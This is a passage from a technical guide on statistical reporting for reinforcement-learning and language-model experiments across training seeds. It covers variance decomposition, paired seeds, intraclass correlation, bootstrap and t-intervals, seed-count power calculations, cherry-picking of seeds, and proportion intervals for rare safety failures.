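That 6.3 is slightly more than the 6 points that separate the policies themselves, because each average still includes some luck from its episodes. This luck can account for much of the measured spread. *Memory or a Clock?* trained networks with and without a memory to find a red ball on small maps that the agent sees only in part, then replayed the finished policies with new random draws for their actions. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between training seeds for the networks with a memory and 37% for those without.

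Noise in the test accounted for 76% of the variation in yes-or-no verdicts on whether a policy had "acquired" the task. Replaying the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of 30 policies. Most of the variation in these verdicts is therefore not evidence that training is unreliable.

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained each method on 50 seeds and tested every policy on the same 50 evaluation seeds. This gives 2,500 episodes per method, but they correctly computed their intervals by resampling the 50 training seeds. In one task, a simulated patient starts to recover only after the agent has visited certain gene sites in a certain order. Standard Q-learning, which keeps no record of that order, managed this in 42.2% of the pooled episodes.

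Those 2,500 episodes clearly aren't independent, because half of the training seeds triggered recovery in most of their episodes, while 16 of the 50 did so in at most 15%. The correct 95% interval is somewhere between about ±2 points, which would apply if the episodes were independent, and ±14 points, which would apply if every policy always succeeded or always failed.

### When every policy gets the same episodes

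The nested formula assumes that each policy gets fresh episodes, but most benchmarks give every policy the same ones. The episode variance then has two parts. Some episodes are hard for every policy ($B_{\text{shared}}$), and some suit one policy better than another ($B_{\text{own}}$). The formula becomes

$$\frac{A}{S}+\frac{B_{\text{own}}}{S\,E}+\frac{C}{S\,E\,R}+\frac{B_{\text{shared}}}{E}$$

*Memory or a Clock?* uses a formula of this form, with maps in place of episodes. More training seeds don't shrink the last term, because all the policies are tested on the same hard episodes. The term cancels in a comparison of two methods on those episodes, but it counts in full for a claim that the score will hold on new episodes.

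Suppose that 300 of the 400 units of episode variance in the example are shared. The standard errors are then:

| Design | Claim about these episodes | Claim about new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, the same 100 episodes | 2.73 | 3.23 |
| 20 seeds, the same 25 episodes | 1.43 | 3.75 |

Twenty seeds with 25 episodes each was the best design in the earlier table. If all the policies run the same 25 episodes, it is still the better design for comparing methods on that benchmark but the worse one for predicting scores on new episodes. A team that wants to predict those scores could give each policy a different set of 25, which brings the standard error back to 1.63.

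In practice, the variance between test maps, which all seeds share, can be the main limit on precision. For the network without a memory, *Memory or a Clock?* estimated a variance of 0.0911 between maps and only 0.0032 between training seeds. With the paper's 64 test maps, the variance between maps alone gives a 95% interval of ±7.4 percentage points for success on new maps, however many seeds the researcher trains. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take at least 140 maps.

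### Comparing two methods with the same seeds

Differences between training seeds can make two groups of runs from the same method look like different methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten policies with identical settings and different seeds, split them into two groups of five, and compared the groups as if they came from different methods. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A random split should produce a value that small only about once in 600 tries, so this split may have been extreme, or the test may have treated correlated points along the learning curves as independent.

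Pairing can remove some of this luck. The researcher trains both methods with the same list of seeds, subtracts one score from the other within each seed, and analyses the differences. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ across seeds and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ seeds is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

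In the running example, with five seeds per method and fresh episodes, the unpaired difference has a standard error of 4.0 points. With a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts that to 1.3.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested pairing by seed in an economic simulator where a government learns to set taxes. One version of the government could also pay a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the two versions' results correlated at 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the objective and the outcome. With one objective, the basic income lowered the wealth Gini, an index of inequality, by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unpaired widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

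Sharma's proposed explanation is that training settles into one of a few tax regimes and the seed largely determines which one, with or without the basic income. Policies trained from the same seed did end up much closer in average GDP than policies trained from different seeds.

Such high correlations are not guaranteed. In *Memory or a Clock?*, the two networks' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds, and the interval for the paired difference is about as wide as unpaired runs would have given, so the correlation must have been close to zero. This is probably because the two networks have different shapes, so the same seed gives them different weights and soon different experience. Nondeterminism was not the cause, since those runs were fully repeatable.

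*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* found correlations around zero even between runs of one method that shared their initial weights and earliest data but no other randomness. Before relying on pairing, a researcher can check whether it helps by running the pilot that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends, which uses about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the per-seed difference. If that is about 1.4 times as large as either method's own standard deviation, pairing is not reducing the noise in the comparison.

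Nondeterminism makes pairing less effective because it adds variation that the two runs don't share. Sharma's derivation assumes that the seed determines all randomness. If scores have a total standard deviation of 6 points between training seeds, and retraining with the same seed would give a standard deviation of 3 points, nondeterminism accounts for 9/36 of the variance. The correlation between paired policies then can't exceed 27/36, or 0.75, so pairing can at most halve the standard error. If retraining with the same seed gave a standard deviation of 5 points instead, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.31, and pairing could reduce the standard error by at most 17%. In both cases, the estimated difference is less precise but still unbiased.

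Runs with the same seed are likely to give different results in robot simulators that run on a GPU. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) trained its policies in Isaac Gym and warns that a fixed seed makes that simulator only potentially deterministic. Two methods with the same seed may therefore start from matching conditions but diverge for reasons unrelated to the methods.

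Pairing can also fail on a deterministic stack if the simulator draws its random numbers from a single sequence, because the two policies' runs soon reach different points in that sequence. Tying each draw to its position, as *ReForge* does, avoids this.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

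Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between groups and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within them. The 0.078 in the clustering example is an ICC with policies as the groups. For a single policy with tasks as the groups, the same example gives 400/425, or 0.94, so an ICC means little unless its author names the groups.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used questions as the groups. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use with three levels of difficulty, and each model attempted every question 64 times. They also tested eight model setups on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark of retrieval from several documents, again with 64 attempts per question.

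The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. (The abstract gives the FRAMES maximum as 0.7118, but the paper's table lists 0.735 for GPT-4o with search.) The last column below is calculated from the published variances. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the variance on that question is $p(1-p)$ and two attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the expected share of disagreements is twice the within-question variance.

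| Benchmark | Model with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Questions on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
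| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

On Level 3, two runs of GPT-5 disagree about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o, which is consistent mainly because it fails almost every question every time. GPT-5 still has the higher ICC, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as a gain in consistency. But the ICC can rise simply because the questions differ more in difficulty for the model. Within-question variance, which the paper also recommends reporting, is a better measure of how steady an agent is.

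The paper also claims that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, but this doesn't follow. GPT-5 is 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o on FRAMES despite a much lower ICC, and whether that gain is real depends on its standard error.

One formula in the paper repeats the clustering mistake by treating all attempts as independent. For GPT-5 on Level 2, with 86 questions and 64 attempts at each, it would give a 95% interval of ±1.3 points. The interval in the results table is ±9.3, which matches the result of averaging each question's attempts first. The paper's variance formula for a fixed budget is also sound, and it shows that using more questions reduces the variance more than making more attempts at each. If the variance between questions is five times the variance between attempts at the same question, 100 questions with four attempts each give a 68% lower standard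 error than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

For complex reasoning, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 attempts per question because the ICC needs that many to stabilize. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the ICC fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. Much of that fall comes from the estimator, because the variance between question averages includes $\sigma_w^2/T$ of noise, where $T$ is the number of attempts, and the paper doesn't subtract it. *Memory or a Clock?* subtracts this noise in its own estimates, and doing the same here would remove most of the bias without extra runs.

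These within-question variances also reflect much more than nondeterminism. The models sampled their answers, searched the live web and lost the point if they took longer than 120 seconds, and another language model judged the results. A deterministic stack with a new seed for each attempt would still show some of this variation. Each model in the study is a single set of weights, so even 64 attempts per question can't show how much a second training run of GPT-5 would differ from the first.

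## How to report a mean and its spread over seeds

Suppose a team trains five policies with the same method, changing only the training seed, and averages each policy's results over episodes into one score out of 100. The scores are 62, 71, 74, 78 and 85, with a mean of 74. The team could correctly report this as "74 ± 4", "74 ± 9" or "74 ± 11", because the number after the ± can be a standard error, a standard deviation or half the width of a confidence interval. Readers can't tell which it is unless the team states it.

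### Four measures of the same five scores

The standard deviation describes how much the policies differ from one another. To compute it, the team subtracts the mean from each score, squares the differences, adds them up, divides by one less than the number of scores and takes the square root:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}=\sqrt{\frac{290}{4}}=8.5$$

The standard error describes the mean instead, and is $s/\sqrt{n}$, or 3.8 here.

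A 95% confidence interval is a range for the method's true mean, the average over an unlimited number of seeds. If many teams ran this experiment and each computed an interval, about 95% of them would contain the true mean. With five runs, the usual interval extends 2.776 standard errors to each side of the sample mean, from 63.4 to 84.6.

A tolerance interval is a range meant to cover the scores of at least a chosen share of individual policies, such as 90%, with a chosen level of confidence. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the interval for 90% of policies at 95% confidence extends 4.275 standard deviations on each side of the mean, from 37.6 to 110.4. No policy can score 110, so the interval mainly shows that five runs are too few for this purpose.

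| Measure | Question | Five scores | With more seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How much do policies from this method differ? | 8.5 | Settles at the true value |
| Standard error | How much would the mean vary in a repeat of the experiment? | 3.8 | Shrinks towards zero |
| 95% confidence interval | Where could the method's true mean lie? | 63.4 to 84.6 | Narrows to a point |
| Tolerance interval | What range covers at least 90% of the policies? | 37.6 to 110.4 | Settles at the true range |

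Mixing up these measures can lead to bad decisions. Someone who plans to train one policy might take "74 ± 4" to mean that it will score between 70 and 78, but two of the team's five policies scored outside that range.

In its author checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, which source of variation it captures and how they calculated it. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, as the tolerance interval above does.

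### Why 1.96 is too small for five runs

Many papers multiply the standard error by 1.96, which would give an interval from 66.5 to 81.5 here. That multiplier is right when the true standard deviation is known, but five scores give only a rough estimate of it. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation itself runs from 5.1 to 24.5. The multiplier from Student's t-distribution accounts for this uncertainty and is larger when there are fewer runs.

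| Runs | Correct multiplier | Half-width if the standard deviation is 8.5 | True coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 76.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 21.2 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 6.1 | 92% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 4.0 | 94% |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true mean. A nominal 95% interval with 88% coverage misses the true mean 12% of the time, more than twice the expected 5%.

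The correct half-width falls quickly up to about five runs and then more slowly. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they added seeds one at a time in *CRAX*, a benchmark for policies that must keep a safety cost low, and they settled on ten seeds.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, explain that the standard deviation describes variation between runs and the confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean. They use 1.96 as the multiplier for intervals from five and ten runs. To check this choice, they compare the two sets of intervals with each other and with a bootstrap on the ten runs, and find close agreement. But these intervals all tend to be too narrow with so few runs, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

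### The bootstrap

The t-interval assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by treating the observed scores as a stand-in for all the scores the method could produce. A program draws five scores at random from the five observed, putting each one back before the next draw, and computes their mean. One sample might be 71, 71, 78, 62 and 85, with a mean of 73.4. The program repeats this thousands of times, sorts the means, and removes the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining means is the 95% percentile bootstrap interval.

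With five scores there are only 3,125 possible draws, so one can list them all. The interval runs from 67.0 to 80.6, narrower than even the 1.96 interval. For normally distributed scores, an interval like this misses the true mean roughly one time in six.

With few runs, a bootstrap interval contains the true mean less often than it should because resampling can't produce a score that the team didn't observe. With three runs, the 95% interval spans the lowest score to the highest, since one resample in 27 picks the lowest score three times. If scores fall equally often on either side of the true mean, all three land on the same side a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

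Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often significance tests give false positives on real training runs. They took 42 scores from one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and tested whether the groups differed. Since all the scores came from the same algorithm, every significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave them only slightly more than 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues therefore prefer Welch's test and advise against a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

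Patterson and colleagues recommend the opposite default, using the bootstrap unless a plot of the scores looks roughly normal, because some algorithms occasionally fail badly. They trained DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs scored far below the rest. The probability that ten runs include no such failures is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In the sample they show, missing the failures made the mean too high and the spread too small, and both the t-interval and the bootstrap interval missed the true mean. The bootstrap needed about 20 runs to become accurate.

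So neither method can correct for a sample that misses part of the distribution. For a single task with about five runs, the t-interval is the better choice because it is at least wide. The individual scores should appear beside it so readers can judge the assumption of normality.

A bootstrap also fails when every score is the same, because every resample then has the same mean and the interval has zero width. Corazza and colleagues used 50,000 resamples for most of their intervals, but where all 50 seeds could succeed or all could fail, they used the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that gives an interval with some width even when every outcome is the same.

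### Many tasks and the interquartile mean

The bootstrap works with fewer runs per task when a benchmark combines scores from dozens of tasks, as many do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per game and reported a single median across the games, with no interval.

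They recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each game separately. If every game has ten runs, each draw contains ten from Pong, ten from Breakout and so on, so it can't replace runs of a hard game with extra runs of an easy one. The average across games varies less than any one game's score because luck in different games partly cancels out. In their test on one algorithm, the percentile interval was reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The games stay fixed, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about performance on other games.

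One very high score can dominate an algorithm's mean across games, while the algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. As a compromise, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs from all games and averages the rest.

On Atari, 95% intervals for the median were wide even with 50 runs per game, while those for the interquartile mean were much narrower. The sample median also has a bias that depends on the number of runs. One algorithm's median differed by 0.03 points between five runs and 100, compared with a lead of 0.08 points over a rival.

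The interquartile mean can also hide failures. For the five example scores it is 74.3, close to the ordinary mean. If the worst policy had scored 2 instead of 62, the ordinary mean would fall to 62.0, but the interquartile mean would still be 74.3. Patterson and colleagues saw a few DQN agents learn to jump off a cliff in every episode. They object to a statistic that drops such agents because the failures are part of how the algorithm behaves. But they accept the interquartile mean across a collection of tasks, where it keeps trivial and impossible games from dominating the result.

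### Intervals for the mean or spread of the policies

Agarwal and colleagues consider confidence intervals better justified than standard deviations when a benchmark has few runs, because they are concerned about false progress. When they recomputed published results with intervals, many claimed improvements on robot-control tasks could no longer be distinguished from noise. On another benchmark, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of being real on a randomly chosen task. A standard deviation doesn't directly show whether a difference between two means could be due to chance.

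Patterson and colleagues advise reporting standard deviations or tolerance intervals when readers care about individual agents, because the mean may not match any agent's performance. They trained 1,000 DQN agents on the Mountain Car task. The mean return was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and a smaller group of agents reached −250. A tight confidence interval around −425 would have been correct, but it would have misled readers about what to expect from one training run.

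Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which preserves the whole distribution. In the example, four of the five policies score above 70 and two score above 75. A paper can report both the confidence interval, which is mainly what readers need to compare methods, and the spread, which is mainly what they need if they will train and deploy one policy. Printing all five scores takes less space than either.

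Both groups' reasoning counts against reporting only a standard error. Patterson and colleagues advise against it because it looks like a confidence interval but has a much lower confidence level. With five runs, the interval from one standard error below the sample mean to one above it contains the true mean only 63% of the time. They put the figure for ten runs at 50%, but the t-distribution gives 66%. Readers can convert a standard error into a confidence interval only if the paper labels it as a standard error and gives the number of runs.

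A tolerance interval that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution needs many runs. It takes at least 46 for the range from the lowest score to the highest to cover at least 90% of policies with 95% confidence. Patterson and colleagues used 50. With five runs, that confidence is about 8%, so listing the scores is less misleading.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new method beats the old one by 10 points. A test can go wrong in two ways: it can find a difference that doesn't exist, or miss one that does. Researchers usually limit the chance of the first error to 5% and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If both methods have variance $\sigma^2$ between training seeds and the true difference is $\Delta$, the number of seeds per method is roughly

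$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 is there because both means are uncertain. With the example's variance of 72.5, detecting 10 points takes $15.7 \times 72.5/100 = 11.4$, or about 12 seeds per method. An exact calculation with the t-distribution gives 13. Detecting 5 points takes about 46, because halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. Pairing the runs by seed can reduce the number of seeds needed if the paired scores are correlated.

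If both methods have a standard deviation of 8.5 points across seeds, a comparison with five seeds per method has only a 37% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. The measured difference must be at least 12.4 points to count as significant, so a significant result would overstate the true 10-point gain.

Colas and colleagues give a real example in which the difference is almost the same size relative to the noise. They compared two versions of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, on a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). They estimated that a one-sided test with five seeds each would miss a real difference of that size 51% of the time. The p-value of 0.1 is two-sided, however, and a two-sided test would miss the difference about 63% of the time. With ten seeds each, the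 difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

With only a few runs per group, a test can give a significant result even when there is no real difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared two groups of five runs of the same DDPG code and found that they differed significantly (p = 0.031).

The formula's least reliable input is $\sigma$, which usually comes from a small pilot study. In the example, the standard deviation was estimated at 8.5 but could plausibly be from 5.1 to 24.5, so the required number of seeds could be anywhere from 5 to 94 instead of 12. Colas and colleagues found that an unlucky but ordinary underestimate from a five-run pilot could lead a researcher to choose 7 seeds when 17 were necessary. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and then using more seeds than the formula gives. When training is expensive, such a pilot may exceed the budget, but a team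 can still calculate the smallest difference its planned number of seeds could detect.

Comparing several methods takes even more runs. At a 5% error rate per comparison, 20 comparisons of identical methods produce one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction divides that rate by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, the multiplier for a five-run interval rises from 2.776 to 4.604, which widens the example's interval to 74.0 ± 17.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this correction or a less strict one that limits the share of false discoveries.

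### Where the figure of 100 seeds comes from

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that a benchmark needs at least 100 seeds for each pair of algorithm and task before its confidence intervals are trustworthy. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic small tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets for each of several seed counts between 10 and 1,000, computed bootstrap intervals from each dataset and checked how often the intervals missed the true value.

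The 100 depends heavily on the details of this test:

- An experiment failed if even one of the eight algorithms' true scores fell outside its interval. This is stricter than asking whether a single interval holds.
- The score was a mean across 14 tasks, with each algorithm's result expressed relative to the others. An uncertain result for one algorithm therefore affected the scores of all of them.
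- The intervals used the percentile bootstrap with a correction for 112 combinations of algorithm and task. With 10,000 resamples, each end of such an interval depends on the two or three most extreme ones.
- The required number varied with the weighting of the tasks. The paper's text gives more than 100 seeds for equal weights, but a figure caption gives 50 for equal weights and 100 for a scheme that sets the weights of the tasks adversarially. With another adversarial scheme, ten were enough, but only because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms.

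Agarwal and colleagues found ten runs per task sufficient under easier conditions, with one algorithm, 26 games and no correction for multiple comparisons. The two results are compatible, but neither gives a number that a team can adopt without looking at its own scores. Patterson and colleagues give no such number either, saying only that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few for a heavily skewed distribution.

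Jordan and colleagues conclude more broadly that ranking algorithms rigorously takes too much computing to be the main form of evidence. They estimate that using 100 seeds instead of the usual one to five would take 20 to 50 times as much computing. They suggest more small, controlled experiments on why an algorithm works. This is sensible for research on methods, but a team deciding whether to release a particular policy still needs performance measurements.

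### Error bars for language models

The same calculation applies to fine-tuning language models, where each run costs more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between training seeds. With that spread, the formula gives 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Gains of 2 points are common in published work, but almost nobody trains 100 models to confirm such a gain.

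The formula needs the standard deviation between training seeds, and *What Broke & Why* warns against substituting the one between prompts.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points between seeds, more than the 6.3-point effect of the most successful change to the training data or recipe. The paper estimates that confirming that effect would take about 11 seeds per method, and confirming a 3.2-point effect about 40. The formula gives roughly these counts for a standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power, which raises the multiplier from 15.7 to 21. If the standard deviation came from just three runs, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so both counts are very rough.

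Other measures varied little across the same three runs. The model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long and was always in Greek. A seed count that is adequate for one measure may therefore be far too small for another, so each measure needs its own error bar.

In some language-model experiments, repeated runs add almost no information. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests methods for estimating the probability of very unlikely outputs. Its main experiments used one run per target output. To check whether one run was enough, the paper tested 264 targets with five runs each. The single runs were justified because differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the estimation error, and differences between targets accounted for the rest.

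*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained computer-use agents on three independent batches of data with eight seeds per batch, in each of three settings. Re-testing a finished agent always gave the same result. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the paper concludes that reseeding is never the main source of variation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the seed's share in this kind of analysis covers only effects that a seed has across all three batches. There is little reason to expect seed 3 to do well on every batch, so most of the effect of changing the seed would appear in the "residual", which the paper counts separately and names as one of the two large sources of variation. The result does show that the choice of data batch matters, and error bars from eight seeds on one batch would leave that variation out.

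A mean can hide separate groups of scores. In one setting in the same paper, the agents' scores formed two groups, but a statistical test with five seeds did not detect this (p = 0.38). The second group became visible only with the tenth seed.

### Choosing seeds after seeing the scores

All the intervals so far assume that the reported seeds are a fair sample. If a team trains ten policies and reports only the best five, the mean rises by 0.74 standard deviations on average, or 6.3 points in the example, and the spread looks smaller. Readers cannot detect this from any interval computed from those five scores. Colas and colleagues note that some papers report averages over only their best runs.

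Patterson and colleagues write that the seed is "NOT a tuneable hyperparameter". A hyperparameter is a setting that a researcher chooses, such as the size of each learning step. Other people can use a good value in their own training, but a lucky seed usually won't help them.

Tuning real settings can cause the same bias. If a team tries ten equally good settings with five seeds each, the best of the ten averages will be about 5.9 points too high in the example, by luck. The usual remedy is to choose the setting with one group of seeds and measure its performance with new ones. Patterson and colleagues point out that the final interval then applies only to the chosen setting, which may not be the best of the ten.

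Excluding failed runs is another way to select seeds. If the team drops the policy that scored 62 on the grounds that its training crashed, the mean rises from 74.0 to 77.0 and the standard deviation falls from 8.5 to 6.1. A power cut is a good reason to restart a run with the same seed, but if training breaks down because the weights grow without limit, that failure is a result of the method and the run should be included in the mean. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform badly because they know of genes that cause the poor performance, but reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping a run.

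Time limits and the choice of checkpoint can hide bad results in ways that are harder to notice. When Patterson and colleagues stopped Mountain Car episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000, the same algorithm appeared better and much more consistent, because the limit cut short its worst episodes. Agarwal and colleagues found that scoring each run by its best point in training instead of its final one changed the results by more than the differences between algorithms. Corazza and colleagues report that scoring each seed by its last checkpoint, without smoothing over earlier ones, made the DQN policies' returns vary more across seeds.

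The simplest protection is to fix the list of seeds before training. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) used seeds 0 to 4 throughout, and consecutive numbers from zero leave little room for choice. Its released files contain the results for each seed and the exact library versions. A team should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until a difference becomes significant raises the rate of false positives. Fixing the list doesn't make those seeds representative, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that a standard list used by everyone could favour some algorithms over others.

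### A minimum report

A report should give the counts behind a score in enough detail for readers to redo the analysis. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* plots every block of robot trials by training seed and marks which models it tested twice. For one group of models, it reports 98 successes in 150 attempts for seed 0 and 32 in 50 for seed 3. These counts show that the success rates are similar, about 65% and 64%, but that the second comes from a third as many attempts.

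The table lists the minimum that a report of a mean over seeds should contain. The last column fills in each item for the five policies, with invented details where the example had none.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-seed values | The score of every training seed, including the worst | 62, 71, 74, 78, 85 |
| Counts at each level | Training seeds, episodes per policy, reruns per episode, and whether the policies share episodes | 5 training seeds; 100 episodes each, the same for every policy; 1 run per episode |
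| Definition of the score | What was averaged, at which checkpoint and with what time limit | Mean episode score at the final checkpoint; limit of 1,000 steps |
| Spread | The measure, and the runs it covers | Standard deviation between training seeds: 8.5 |
| Interval | The method, the level, the number of independent runs and any correction for multiple comparisons | 95% t-interval over 5 training seeds: 63.4 to 84.6; no correction |
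| Excluded or crashed runs | The rule, when the team set it, and how many runs it affected | Set before training: restart after a hardware fault with the same seed; count failed training as 0; no runs affected |
| Choice of seeds | The list, when the team fixed it, and which seeds it used for tuning | Seeds 0 to 4, fixed before training; settings tuned on seeds 100 to 109 |

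## Safety failures that a mean over seeds can hide

The per-seed values in a minimum report matter most when the score is a rate of safety failures. Suppose two teams each train five policies and count how often each policy breaks a rule, such as a ban on deleting files without permission. The first team's policies all break the rule in 2% of episodes. Four of the second team's policies never break it, and the fifth breaks it in 10% of episodes. The mean is 2% for both teams.

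Over 50 episodes, a policy picked at random from either group breaks the rule once on average, but the chance of at least one violation differs. It is 64% for every policy in the even group. In the uneven group, it is 99.5% for the bad policy and zero for the others, so a random pick has a 20% chance. If a single violation would be a disaster, a random pick from the uneven group is safer, and a team that finds and discards the bad policy removes the risk. But a team that looks only at the mean may release the bad policy, believing that it fails in one episode out of 50 when it fails in one out of ten.

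The training seed can noticeably change a model's safety score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on the same data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators with five training seeds on each of two datasets, then tested every model with five generation seeds. For the dataset without unsafe images, the training seed accounted for 55% of the variance in the share of unsafe output, mainly because two of the five training seeds led to less unsafe output. For the dataset with 1.21% unsafe images, the training seed accounted for only 6%. The paper's 95% interval for the first dataset, 16.7% to 18.8%, is as narrow as it would be if all 25 measurements were independent. Treating only the five training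 seeds as independent widens it to about 15% to 20%. The wider interval is still below the second dataset's interval of 21.5% to 22.1%, so the paper's conclusion that unsafe training data raises unsafe output holds.

A standard deviation would show that the uneven group's failure rates vary, but it would be misleading about how. The five rates give "2% ± 4.5%", or −2.5% to 6.5%, a range that includes impossible negative rates and excludes the policy that fails 10% of the time. A 95% t-interval for the mean, −3.6% to 7.6%, has the same two faults. A symmetric range fits badly when most rates are close to zero, because they can vary much further upwards than downwards.

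### Counts and intervals for each seed

It is better to print the counts for every seed, such as 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 violations in 100 episodes each, and to give each rate an interval that suits a proportion. The usual normal formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable because its interval has zero width when every outcome is the same and can extend below 0 or above 1 (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

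The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ episodes, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The extra terms move the interval's centre towards one half and give it some width even when $\hat p$ is zero. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%.

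| Violations in 100 episodes | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The simulations drew the true rate evenly from 0 to 1, so few of them involved rare events. For a policy that fails in 2% of episodes, an interval computed from 100 episodes contains the true rate about 87% of the time. Nearly all the misses understate the failure rate, because 13% of the time the policy completes all 100 episodes without a failure and the formula gives "0% ± 0%".

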